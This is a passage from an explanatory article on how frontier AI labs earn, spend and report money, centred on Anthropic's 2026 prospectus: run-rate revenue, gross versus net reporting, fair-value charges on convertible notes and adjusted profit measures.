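# Financial Incentives at Frontier AI Labs: Compute Commitments, Stock Market Listings and Accounting

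## How frontier AI labs earn, spend and report money

Frontier AI labs are the companies, or parts of companies, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), xAI (Grok), Meta's AI lab and the Chinese labs Zhipu and MiniMax. xAI belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. All of these labs depend on compute, which is the computing power used to train models and run them for customers. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres.

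Compute is costly, and labs have to order it before they know how much they will sell. Anthropic typically signs for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public. Some labs have promised their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, and several have sold shares to the public or plan to. A common worry is that these commitments and pressure from public shareholders will lead a lab to skimp on safety work or release its models too early. Most of the evidence about this financial pressure is in the companies' accounts, so testing the worry requires some accounting.

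### Where the money comes from

Most customers pay a lab either a fixed subscription or a fee based on usage. Claude Pro costs $20 a month and the Max plans, which have higher limits, cost $100 or $200, according to *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. Subscribers pay the same fee however much they use the model, up to the plan's limit, so a heavy user costs the lab more to serve than a light user on the same plan.

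Businesses and software developers more often pay by the token, a small piece of text or other data that a model processes. Input tokens (a question, a contract, some code to read) are cheaper than output tokens. Sacra lists Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50. If a programmer asks Claude to fix a bug, and the model reads 500,000 tokens of code and writes 50,000, the job costs $3 on Opus 5.5 ($2 for input and $1 for output) and $7.50 on Fable 5.1. A model that works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps, can use a large number of tokens, so a lab's sales can grow even if it gains no new customers.

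Sacra reports that usage fees made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions 21%. The mix differs from lab to lab. OpenAI has a much larger consumer audience, more than a billion people a week, and has begun testing advertisements in the free and low-cost versions of ChatGPT.

Many business customers buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, on the same bill as their cloud computing. Strauss and O'Reilly write that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes from these sales. The cloud company keeps a share of each payment. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the full payment as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a selling cost. Accountants call this gross reporting; under net reporting, Anthropic would count only the part it keeps as revenue. Fried (2026),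 in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, points out that the three cloud companies also invest in Anthropic, supply its compute and compete with it.

Labs also raise money from investors, who buy new shares or lend through convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares. This money does not count as revenue, because the lab has sold only a stake in itself. Anthropic has received much more from investors than from sales. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total the company raised before its stock market listing at about $141 billion, compared with roughly $38 billion of sales from the start of 2025 to September 2026.

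### Where the money goes

Compute is the biggest expense, and a lab uses it for training, research and serving customers. To train a model, the lab runs an enormous body of data through thousands of chips and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. The lab pays for all of this before the first sale, and the cost doesn't depend on how many people later use the model. Research uses compute for small trial runs, unsuccessful experiments and safety tests. Serving, which engineers call inference, means running the finished model for customers. Every request takes chip time, so the cost of serving rises with use.

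A lab can earn more from each answer than the answer costs to produce and still lose money, because it is already paying to train the next model. Cutting training would raise its profit at once, but its customers might then leave for a rival's newer model.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving Anthropic's customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. Its total compute and infrastructure expense for that period was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Serving paying customers therefore accounted for at most about 27% of that expense. Kahn also puts the cost of computing for research at $9.7 billion, which cannot be right because it exceeds the total. That figure may include researchers' pay.

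Labs employ few people relative to their revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $6.6 million per employee, according to Fried's figures. But labs compete hard for researchers and pay them partly in shares, which uses no cash but reduces existing owners' percentage of the company.

### The three financial statements

Larch is an invented lab whose customers pay it $100 million for AI services in one year. Its income statement for that year starts with sales and subtracts costs in a set order.

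| Line | Larch, $ million | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | Subscriptions and usage fees |
| Cost of revenue | −40 | Compute for serving customers |
| **Gross profit** | **60** | Revenue minus cost of revenue |
| Research and development | −70 | Training, experiments, researchers' pay |
| Sales and marketing | −20 | Sales staff, advertising, the cloud companies' share |
| General and administrative | −10 | Lawyers, accountants, offices |
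| **Operating income** | **−40** | The result of running the business |
| Interest earned | 5 | Income from money in the bank |
| Fair-value charge | −65 | Rise in the value of convertible notes |
| Tax | 0 | |
| **Net income** | **−100** | The "bottom line" |

Revenue here means recognised revenue, the sales that accounting rules let a company record for a period that has ended. If a customer pays on 1 December for a year's subscription, Larch can record only one month's share of the payment by the end of December.

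The fair-value charge in the table arises because Larch's noteholders will one day receive shares. When investors value Larch more highly, those future shares become more valuable, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss to Larch, even though it pays nothing. A higher valuation can therefore produce a very large net loss.

The cash flow statement tracks money into and out of the bank. Larch starts from its net loss of 100 and adds back the costs that used no cash: the fair-value charge of 65, 15 of pay in shares, and 5 of depreciation. The depreciation is this year's portion of the 25 Larch paid for servers that will last five years. Operating cash flow is therefore −15. Subtracting the full 25 spent on the servers, which is capital spending, gives a free cash flow of −40. Investors put in 200 through convertible notes, so Larch's bank balance rose from 40 to 200 during the year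 despite the net loss.

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on a single day. Larch owns $200 million in cash and servers now worth $20 million. It owes noteholders $265 million, which is the $200 million they lent plus the $65 million rise in the notes' value. Shareholders' equity is therefore −$45 million, so Larch looks insolvent on paper despite having $200 million in the bank. Once the notes turn into shares, the debt disappears and equity becomes $220 million. Anthropic's accounts followed a similar pattern in the first half of 2026, when it had a net loss of $80 billion even though its operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

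Tully puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $122 billion and Fried puts them at more than $130 billion, though both took the number from the same filing. Even for a cash figure, it helps to check the date and which investments are included.

Most future bills don't appear in any of the three statements. If Larch signs a contract to buy $500 million of cloud computing over the next five years, it records no expense until the supplier makes the capacity available. Until then, the promise, known as a compute commitment, appears only in the notes to the statements. Equipment leases, however, go on the balance sheet once the lease begins. Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic is moving from cloud services towards such leases, which will change what its profit figures mean.

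### Audits, GAAP and home-made measures

An auditor is an independent accountant who examines a company's records and gives an opinion on whether its financial statements follow accounting rules. A full audit normally happens once a year. Auditors have examined Anthropic's accounts for 2025, but the results for the first nine months of 2026, which commentators quote far more often, were unaudited when the company published them. Unaudited results in an official filing still have to follow accounting rules, but the company is somewhat more likely to revise them later.

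In the United States, generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP) determine when a sale counts as revenue, how a company spreads the cost of its servers over time and how it accounts for convertible notes. Companies listed in Hong Kong usually follow international or Hong Kong standards, so comparing a Chinese lab with an American one line by line requires some care.

Companies also publish measures of their own, most commonly adjusted operating income, which is operating income without the costs the company chooses to exclude. Larch would exclude the 15 it paid in shares and report an adjusted operating loss of 25 instead of 40. Anthropic's adjustments turn a loss into a profit. EconoTimes, citing the filing, reported an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, while Tully reported an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion for the same period. US rules let a company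 include such a figure in an official filing if it gives the nearest GAAP figure at least equal prominence and shows how it got from one to the other.

Some measures that labs define themselves have no close GAAP equivalent. Anthropic's "compute efficiency" is its revenue divided by its compute expense, which came to 1.72 in the third quarter of 2026. Sacra warns against treating this ratio as a profit margin on serving customers, because the expense covers other work too. Another such measure is run-rate revenue, a short period's sales scaled up to a year. Anthropic gave a run rate of $65 billion in July, though it had not yet made that much in a year. Its sales were about $5.4 billion a month, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*.

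### What a prospectus contains

Before a company sells shares to the public, it files a document called a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, usually on Form S-1. It may first send the SEC a confidential draft, which does not oblige it to go further. In June, Anthropic (2026) said its draft gave it "the option to go public". After SEC staff review the draft, the company files publicly and must wait 15 days before starting its roadshow, the round of sales meetings with investors. It may amend the document several times, and it cannot sell shares until the registration takes effect.

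The rules normally require three years of audited income and cash flow statements and two year-end balance sheets, with unaudited figures for the months since. Managers have to explain the results, say how they will use the money, and disclose who owns and controls the company. They also have to list what could go wrong. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counted 94 pages in Anthropic's list.

The SEC does not vouch for the contents of a prospectus. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. A prospectus is still more reliable than a press release because investors can sue over false or misleading statements in it.

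Strauss and O'Reilly, who direct the AI Disclosures Project, complained in early November that Anthropic's long filing did not state how much it earns through each cloud company or how much it pays each one. Anthropic also had not filed its contracts to buy compute from them, although SEC rules require a company to disclose contracts on which its business substantially depends. They also wanted Anthropic to report how many tokens it processes, with the revenue and cost per token. Oil producers have to report the equivalent figures for barrels, but no rule requires AI labs to do so for tokens.

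### Which labs publish accounts

A company listed on a US exchange reports its results every quarter and publishes audited accounts every year, while Hong Kong requires listed companies to report at least twice a year.

| Company | Lab | Exchange | Listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Google DeepMind | Nasdaq | August 2004 |
| Meta | Meta's AI division | Nasdaq | May 2012 |
| Zhipu | Zhipu | Hong Kong | January 2026 |
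| MiniMax | MiniMax | Hong Kong | January 2026 |
| SpaceX | xAI | Nasdaq | June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic | Nasdaq | 19 November 2026 |
| OpenAI | OpenAI | None yet | Expected in 2027 |

Anthropic, Zhipu and MiniMax are purely AI companies, so their accounts cover little besides the lab. SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet, and it reports its AI business as a segment, which is a part of the company with its own revenue and profit lines but not a full set of statements. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) describes that segment as losing more than $6 billion a year. The date of Anthropic's first day of trading is from Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

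OpenAI has published no accounts. On 8 June 2026 it announced that it had submitted a confidential S-1 and had not decided on timing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Its audited statement for 2025, which shows revenue of $13.07 billion, became public through the journalist Ed Zitron, and the *Financial Times* verified it. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, treats the document as "reported, not filed". That caution seems right, because an auditor has checked the numbers but OpenAI has not put them before investors in a prospectus.

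The finances of Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab are harder to see, even though their parent companies have published audited accounts for years. Alphabet divides its results into Google's consumer services, its cloud business and a group of smaller ventures, and puts much of the cost of developing general AI models into a central line with other shared expenses. Meta splits its results between its social apps and its virtual-reality division. Neither company reports a separate profit or loss for its AI lab, and both can pay for the lab out of advertising profits, so outsiders have little information about what it costs or whether it could support itself.

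When a lab publishes its finances, it helps to start with revenue, because growth rates and profit margins both depend on how the lab counted it. Profit comes next, then the commitments, which profit figures mostly leave out. A reader can then ask whether sales, cash and new borrowing will cover those commitments. The answer depends partly on suppliers, some of whom also own shares in the lab, and on what shareholders expect and how much power they have to insist on it. Claims about safety spending and release dates come last, because a lab that can pay its bills for years has less reason to rush a model out than one that needs next quarter's sales to pay them.

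## How to read revenue figures

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the prospectus figures in Tunguz's *We Are All Junior Talent Now*. At the end of October 2026, the company reported run-rate revenue of $81 billion. These numbers are consistent, but they measure different things. Headlines often compare one lab's run rate with another's annual sales. To compare two revenue figures, a reader needs to know what period each one covers, whose money it includes and how likely the sales are to continue.

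### What period the figure covers

Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13, because thirteen 28-day periods make up 364 days, and then adding one month's subscription fees multiplied by 12. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, found this formula in the company's November filing. Willison (2026) quotes a Reuters columnist who had already described the same method in May.

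Suppose Larch, the invented lab with revenue of $100 million for the year, collected $10 million in usage fees in the last 28 days of December and $4 million in subscriptions that month. Its run rate would be $130 million plus $48 million, or $178 million. That is higher than the year's revenue, without any exaggeration, because Larch sold much more in December than in January and the year's revenue includes both months. The two measures agree only when sales are flat, and the gap widens as growth speeds up. If Larch's sales were shrinking, its run rate would be lower than its revenue for the year.

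Anthropic had a gap of this size in 2025. 董's *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that relays Bloomberg's reporting, contrasts revenue of about $4.6 billion for the year with the run rate of more than $9 billion that Anthropic was giving at the time. Growth during the year explains nearly all of the difference. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion over the year, and The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that it was $4 billion in July. If it climbed steadily between those points, it averaged $2.5 billion in the first half of the year and $6.5 billion in the second. Six months at each rate would produce $4.5 billion in sales, very close to the audited $4.6 billion. The estimate for the first half is $1.25 billion, and Anthropic later reported $1.2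 billion.

OpenAI's figures have a similar ratio. According to the Bloomberg reporting that 董 relays, the company expected revenue of about $35 billion for all of 2026 and a run rate of around $70 billion by the end of December. Fast growth could explain this gap too. But both of OpenAI's figures were forecasts in October, while Anthropic had already made its 2025 sales when Bloomberg compared the figures.

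Anthropic's $81 billion run rate is higher than its third-quarter accounts imply, mostly because the run rate reflects sales in October and the quarter ended in September. The company recognised $16.956 billion in revenue that quarter, or $67.8 billion annualised. It put its July run rate at $65 billion, and Ehsan calculates about $71 billion for the end of September. If August's run rate was halfway between those figures, revenue for the three months would be about $17 billion, very close to what the company reported.

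A run rate is still easy to misread. Every extra $100 million of usage fees in the 28-day window adds $1.3 billion to the run rate, so a few large projects can move it noticeably. Anthropic warns in the filing that holidays can make the figure swing and that it may include fees from customers who later turn out to have broken its usage policies. Nobody outside the company has verified the figure. Anthropic also expects run-rate growth to slow, possibly sharply, and does not offer the number as a forecast.

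### Whose money the figure includes

When a business buys Claude through Amazon, it isn't obvious which company is the seller. Under US accounting rules, the answer depends on which company controls the service before the customer receives it. A company that controls the service is the "principal" and reports revenue gross, meaning it counts the full price the customer pays. A company that only arranges for another to provide the service is an "agent" and reports revenue net, meaning it counts only the fee or commission it keeps. Control can be hard to determine when the product is a model running on another company's chips, so accountants look at who has to deliver a working service, who loses money if capacity goes unsold and who sets the price.

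Anthropic reports sales through cloud companies gross because it considers itself the principal and treats those companies as sales channels. OpenAI records only its own share of certain sales through partners such as Microsoft. Both methods comply with GAAP, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). Francine McKenna, an accounting professor whom Mills consulted, attributes the difference to how each lab sees its role, including who controls the relationship with the customer.

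In this example, a customer pays $100 for AI services through a cloud company. *Annualized Enron Rate* (Zitron, 2026) cites a Reuters figure that Anthropic's cloud partners keep about 16% of such sales. The $40 cost of serving the customer, used below, is an assumption.

| | Gross reporting | Net reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Compute for serving the customer | −$40 | −$40 |
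| **Gross profit** | **$60** | **$44** |
| Cloud company's share, as a selling cost | −$16 | None |
| **Profit on the sale** | **$44** | **$44** |
| Gross profit as a share of revenue | 60% | 52% |
| Final profit as a share of revenue | 44% | 52% |

The lab keeps $44 either way. Gross reporting makes revenue 19% higher. It also raises the gross margin, because the cloud company's share is subtracted after gross profit is calculated, but it lowers the final margin, because the same $44 is divided by a larger revenue figure. An investor who thinks a lab is worth 20 times its revenue would value this sale at $2,000 under gross reporting and $1,680 under net reporting.

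Gross revenue can also hide a worsening deal. If the cloud company raised its share from $16 to $20, a lab that reports net would show revenue falling from $84 to $80. A lab that reports gross would still show $100, and readers would have to look in its selling costs to find the change.

The choice between gross and net reporting appears to make only a modest difference to Anthropic's revenue. Google and Amazon made 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, according to the Reuters reporting that Zitron cites. If they kept 16% of that money, net reporting would have reduced Anthropic's revenue by about 7.5%, from $4.6 billion to roughly $4.25 billion.

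The effect on OpenAI's reported figures was much larger. In September 2026 Axios and other outlets put its run rate at about $70 billion. On 8 October Mills reported that it was $50 billion. The higher number came from information shared with investors, who wanted to see what OpenAI's sales would look like under Anthropic's method. Technology shares fell that day, partly because investors worried that OpenAI was growing more slowly than they had thought.

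That explanation conflicts with what OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in September, when it described the $70 billion as a net figure, according to a passage that Zitron quotes. The arithmetic is also odd. Zitron puts Microsoft's cut at roughly 20%. If partners kept 20% of each sale, a $20 billion adjustment would imply $100 billion in partner sales, and OpenAI's $80 billion share would exceed its entire run rate. So either the partners keep a far larger part of these sales or the $70 billion included something else. Adding to the confusion, $70 billion was also circulating as a forecast, because OpenAI expected its run rate to approach that figure by the end of the year.

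董 recounts that investors who tried to put the two labs' revenue on the same basis concluded that they didn't have enough information. An exact conversion requires the value of sales through each partner and the share each partner keeps. OpenAI has published neither, and Anthropic's prospectus does not break down its cloud sales by company. Rough conversions give very different impressions of the gap. With partner sales counted in full, OpenAI's disputed $70 billion was about level with Anthropic's $71 billion at the end of September. If Anthropic's figure is instead reduced by 7.5%, as in the 2025 estimate, it falls to about $66 billion, and OpenAI's $50 billion is about a quarter smaller.

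### How durable the sales are

Investors often call a run rate "ARR", for annual recurring revenue, a term from subscription software, where it had a stricter meaning. Customers typically paid for each user a year at a time, and software companies distinguished ARR from recognised revenue and from contracts that customers had signed but not yet started using. Fortune (2025) reports that 80% to 90% of the value of those contracts usually became ARR. Few customers left, so investors could predict next year's sales fairly well.

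Anthropic earns far more from usage fees than from subscriptions. If a bank has a yearly software licence for 1,000 users but needs only 700, the software company loses no income until the renewal date. If the same bank's programmers use 30% fewer tokens, Anthropic's income from the bank can fall by 30% that month. Kahn notes that customers can also leave at any time. An analyst interviewed by Morningstar called the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual", which seems fair. Signed contracts for future sales are a separate figure, which is most useful when compared with what a lab has promised to spend.

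Anthropic also probably couldn't maintain its sales if it stopped releasing models for a year. More than 80% of its third-quarter revenue came from models it had released in the previous six months. In *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, Kedrosky (2026) sees a company racing to replace its products before customers leave. That may be too pessimistic, because the 80% includes revenue from existing customers who switched from one Claude model to the next. The percentage shows how quickly customers change models, but a reader would need figures on how much last year's customers spend this year to know how many are leaving.

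*The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026) reports that Anthropic's top five customers account for 25% of its revenue. If that share applied to the third quarter, the five paid an average of about $850 million each in three months, and losing one would reduce sales by around 5%. The wider customer base is growing quickly, though. Damodaran reports that 1,900 businesses now spend more than $1 million a year on Claude, up from fewer than 100 a year earlier. The number spending at least $100,000 rose from about 950 to more than 11,900, according to Ehsan.

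A broad customer base protects a lab against losing any one customer, but less well against a recession, when many companies may cut their spending together. Damodaran points out that nobody has tested this yet. Anthropic argues that customers will build Claude so deeply into their work that they won't want to remove it, while Damodaran thinks spending on AI agents could rise and fall with the economy. Anthropic has had large revenues only during a boom, so its sales history cannot settle the question.

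Anthropic's dependence on cloud companies for sales is a separate weakness. A cloud company could steer its customers towards a rival model or demand a larger share of each sale. It has a reason to limit such pressure, because customers who want Claude can buy it from another cloud company or directly from Anthropic, although switching is inconvenient for a business that keeps its data and billing in one place. The cloud companies are also Anthropic's suppliers and shareholders, which further complicates their incentives.

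Price cuts have already reduced sales growth. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, to about $17 billion. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the amended prospectus that lower prices on new model versions and contractual discounts took about $600 million off that increase. At the old prices and discounts, the same usage would have raised revenue by roughly $6 billion. That is still less than the $6.8 billion Anthropic added in the second quarter, so lower prices and discounts account for less than half of the slowdown. Lower prices may also have encouraged some of the extra usage, in which case they reduced revenue by less than $600 million overall.

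Damodaran mentions several other causes: OpenAI gained market share, Anthropic was short of compute and some businesses moved to cheaper open-source models. A lab that lacks the compute to serve all its customers may grow again when new data centres open, but more compute won't bring back customers who have found a cheaper model good enough.

*The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026) cites estimates that the price of any fixed level of ability falls about tenfold a year. A million tokens from a model at the level of GPT-3, an early OpenAI system, cost $60 in 2021 and $0.06 in 2024. A lab that kept selling the same model at market prices would need ten times the usage each year to keep its revenue constant. Nicolas accepts that individual models are commodities but argues that a lab can still earn good money by staying ahead of the others. Anthropic's price list somewhat supports this, since Fable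 5.1 costs two and a half times as much per token as Opus 5.5. Kedrosky expects such premiums to shrink as rival models become more alike. Future prices for the newest models, rather than for old ones, should show which of them is right.

### What the critics got right

Zitron calls run rates "stupid, made up numbers". He argues that multiplying usage fees up to a year makes little sense because they are not recurring, and that companies can pick whichever period makes them look best. He also complains that Anthropic gave investors its $65 billion figure without defining it. His article quotes a newsletter, *Irrational Analysis*, which claimed that some investors had multiplied sales from a single day, 31 July, by 365.

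Anthropic's audited revenue for 2025 is almost exactly what the run rates published during that year implied, so the charge that the figures were invented fails, at least for Anthropic. Anthropic's prospectus also gives the definition Zitron wanted. The formula always uses the latest 28 days, so Anthropic cannot choose its best month of the year, although it can choose when to announce a new figure. Zitron's point about usage fees still holds, because an audit can confirm that customers paid for their tokens last year but not that they will buy as many next year. His criticism is also stronger against OpenAI, which has not published a formula and whose run rate changed by $20 billion in one news story.

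Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, is less bothered by the choice between gross and net. He accepts either method if a company applies it consistently and explains it clearly, but he objects to run rates getting attention at all. In the Bloomberg comments that 董 relays, he compares this attention to studying a kindergartner's report card. He thinks the important question is how much these companies must eventually sell to cover their spending and justify valuations above $1 trillion.

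Annual accounts, though, go out of date quickly at a company growing this fast. An $81 billion run rate means Anthropic sold more than $6 billion of services in about four weeks of October, more than in all of 2025, the last audited year. Damodaran is right that the long-run question matters more, but the audited figures do not settle it. Once he had the prospectus, he valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion, assuming its annual revenue would approach $1 trillion by 2036. His worst case for that year was $200 billion and his best was $1.5 trillion, according to 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收* (2026).

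The most specific complaints came from Cape Fear Advisors (2026), a research firm, in *Anthropic, First Read*, published the day the prospectus became public. The firm pointed out that Anthropic reports cloud sales gross, and objected that it gave its third-quarter revenue only as a multiple, 86 times its revenue in the last quarter of 2024. Revenue in that earlier quarter was $197 million, which implies about $16.9 billion for the third quarter. On this estimate, the third quarter was the first on record in which Anthropic's revenue grew by fewer dollars than in the quarter before.

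Mowshowitz replied to people who suspected Anthropic of hiding a bad quarter. The company filed only 26 days after the quarter ended, which he thought was too soon to prepare full statements, and anyone could work out the revenue from the ratio. He expected the missing results in the next amendment. Anthropic published them a week later, and the revenue was within 0.1% of what the ratio implied. This removes the reason to suspect concealment but confirms the slowdown, since revenue rose by $5.4 billion after rising by $6.8 billion in the second quarter. These results are unaudited. An auditor has approved the gross treatment of cloud sales for 2025, which means that the method follows the rules, but not that the figures are comparable with OpenAI's.

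October's sales suggest that growth picked up again, although one month is weak evidence. If November and December matched October, Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue would be about $20 billion, $3.3 billion more than in the third quarter. For quarterly revenue to rise by $5.4 billion again, the company's run rate would have to average about $89 billion across the fourth quarter.

In a follow-up article, Cape Fear Advisors argued that six quarters of accounts are too few for a confident forecast. It calculated that revenue in the following year would be about $82 billion if the third quarter's slowdown continued, while the growth rates it measured from the prospectus all implied $193 billion or more. The October run rate of $81 billion a year makes the lower figure look less likely, because the company would have to stop growing almost completely to end up there. The run rate is much weaker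 evidence for $193 billion, which would require sales to average well over twice October's level across the year.

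## How to read profits and losses

Anthropic reported revenue of $16.956 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Its accounts for that quarter also show an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion, a loss of $567 million and a loss of $23.3 billion. All three results are correct, but each includes different costs, and the largest cost used no cash.

### From revenue to the operating loss

The table lists the quarter's results in the order of an income statement, using figures Sacra took from the amended prospectus. Rows marked with an asterisk show what remains after subtracting the published lines.

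| Line | Third quarter of 2026, $ million |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16,956 |
| Compute and infrastructure | −9,863 |
| All other operating costs* | −7,660 |
| **Operating income** | **−567** |
| Fair-value charge | −21,936 |
| Everything else, including interest and tax* | −788 |
| **Net income** | **−23,291** |

Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute. Its other operating costs included $1.07 billion of pay in shares and $1.96 billion of charitable contributions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026). That leaves about $4.6 billion for salaries, marketing, offices and the cloud companies' share of sales. If those companies handled 40% of sales and kept 16% of that revenue, their share was roughly $1.1 billion.

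A quarter earlier, Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.555 billion. Revenue then rose by $5.4 billion, but operating costs rose by $6.9 billion. Anthropic attributes the loss "primarily" to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

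Anthropic needed the short-term compute because demand was higher than it had expected. *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) explains that capacity bought at short notice costs more than capacity booked far ahead. The $5.0 billion is the full price of computing power that Anthropic used, although the article calls it a "charge", which makes it sound like a one-off penalty. Anthropic would have paid most of that money for the same capacity under a long contract, so it could have avoided only the premium for short notice.

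If short-term compute cost only 13% more than long-term compute, that premium would have been enough to cause Anthropic's $567 million loss. The same capacity would have cost about $4.4 billion as long-term compute. At a premium of 50%, the company would have saved $1.7 billion by using long-term compute and reported an operating profit of $1.1 billion. The donation charge was also larger than the loss, so removing either the premium or the donation charge could have made the quarter profitable.

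The expensive compute may still have been a good purchase. A lab short of chips has to limit its customers' usage or delay its research, and it can stop renting short-term capacity fairly soon if demand falls. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors it will replace this capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its own dedicated data centres open. That should improve its profit margin while sales are growing, but it would also leave the company with more bills it cannot cancel if sales stop growing.

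Reporters sometimes copy these figures wrongly, and a reader can often catch the mistake by checking whether the periods add up. Deutscher gives Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss as $536 million, but the company lost $693 million in the first half and $1.260 billion over the first nine months, which leaves $567 million for the third quarter.

### What the adjusted profit leaves out

To reach its adjusted operating income, Anthropic adds back the donation charge and the pay in shares.

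| Measure | Third quarter of 2026, $ million | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Operating income | −567 | −3% |
| Operating income before the donation charge | 1,393 | 8% |
| Adjusted operating income | 2,463 | 15% |
| Net income | −23,291 | −137% |

Adjusted profit in the second quarter was about $2.2 billion, or 19% of revenue. It rose by roughly $300 million in the third quarter, while operating income fell by $1.5 billion. Most of that difference arose because Anthropic excluded about $3.0 billion of costs from adjusted profit in the third quarter, compared with about $1.2 billion in the second.

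The donation charge comes from Anthropic matching its employees' gifts to charity. There is a fairly good case for excluding it, because the matching used no cash in the quarter and has little to do with how much customers pay for Claude or how much Claude costs to run. But Anthropic may match more gifts in later quarters, and an investor who treats every such charge as a one-off will overestimate what shareholders eventually receive.

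Excluding pay in shares is harder to justify. Anthropic would have to pay researchers more cash if it stopped giving them shares, so the awards replace an ordinary business cost. An investor who wants to exclude the donations but count the share awards as a cost would use the 8% margin in the table.

This cost will probably grow. At the end of September, Anthropic had $32.3 billion of share awards that it had not yet recorded as an expense, according to EconoTimes. If it spread that amount evenly over four years, a common period for such awards, it would record about $2.0 billion a quarter, nearly twice the third-quarter figure. Some start-ups make awards conditional on a stock market listing, which can push a large part of the expense into the quarter when they list. Adjusted operating income would exclude this expense entirely, so the gap between the two measures could widen even if the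 business didn't change.

Anthropic included the $5.0 billion of short-term compute in its adjusted costs, although it could have presented the premium as temporary. The fall in its adjusted margin from 19% to 15% therefore reflects a real increase in costs relative to sales.

### Why a rising valuation produces a loss

The largest number in Anthropic's third-quarter accounts, the $21.9 billion fair-value charge, came mainly from its convertible notes. Suppose an investor lends Larch, the invented lab from earlier, $100 million through a note that will convert into 10 million shares, worth $10 each when the loan is made. A year later, new investors pay $30 a share, so Larch raises the recorded debt to $300 million and reports a $200 million loss.

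Now suppose the same investor had simply bought 10 million shares at $10.

| | Convertible note | Ordinary shares |
|---|---|---|
| Cash Larch receives | $100 million | $100 million |
| Shares the investor ends up with | 10 million | 10 million |
| Value of those shares a year later | $300 million | $300 million |
| Loss Larch reports | $200 million | None |

Larch has the same cash and the same owners in both cases. The loss appears only in the first because accounting rules treat the note as a debt until it converts, while a company generally doesn't revalue ordinary shares it has already sold. Existing owners gave up the same amount in both cases, since Larch could have sold those 10 million shares for $300 million if it had waited.

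Conversely, if Larch's share price then fell from $30 to $20, the note would be worth $200 million and Larch would report a gain of $100 million, even though investors had lost confidence in it. A net loss of this kind therefore often means that investors have become more confident in the company.

Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May, according to Sacra. EconoTimes reports that the company recorded fair-value charges of $72.4 billion in the first half of 2026. For the first nine months, these charges made up about $94 billion of a $104 billion net loss, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports that an accounting charge also made up $34 billion of the $42 billion net loss in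 2025.

These charges are estimates, because a private company has no daily share price. Anthropic had to estimate the value of its notes and similar contracts at the end of each quarter. Cape Fear Advisors lists such valuations among the hardest judgements in a frontier lab's accounts. An auditor does not have to identify the matters it found most difficult to check until a company's first annual report after listing, so investors in Anthropic's offering did not have that list when they bought shares.

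Anthropic's net loss includes more than its operating loss and the fair-value charge. In the first half, those two added up to $73.1 billion, but the net loss was $80.7 billion. Other items below the operating line added a further $7.7 billion to the loss. In the third quarter, those items added only $0.8 billion. Subtracting only the fair-value charge from the net loss to get "the real loss" treats these other items as if they were costs of running Claude.

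A company stops revaluing a note once it converts into shares. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic's notes had in effect already converted by October, so the $80 billion figure is a poor guide to future results. The fourth-quarter accounts may still include a final revaluation.

### From a loss to cash in the bank

The operating loss is the easiest starting point for explaining how Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, because it excludes the fair-value charge.

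| First half of 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Operating loss | −0.69 |
| Costs excluded from the adjusted figure, mainly pay in shares | +2.31 |
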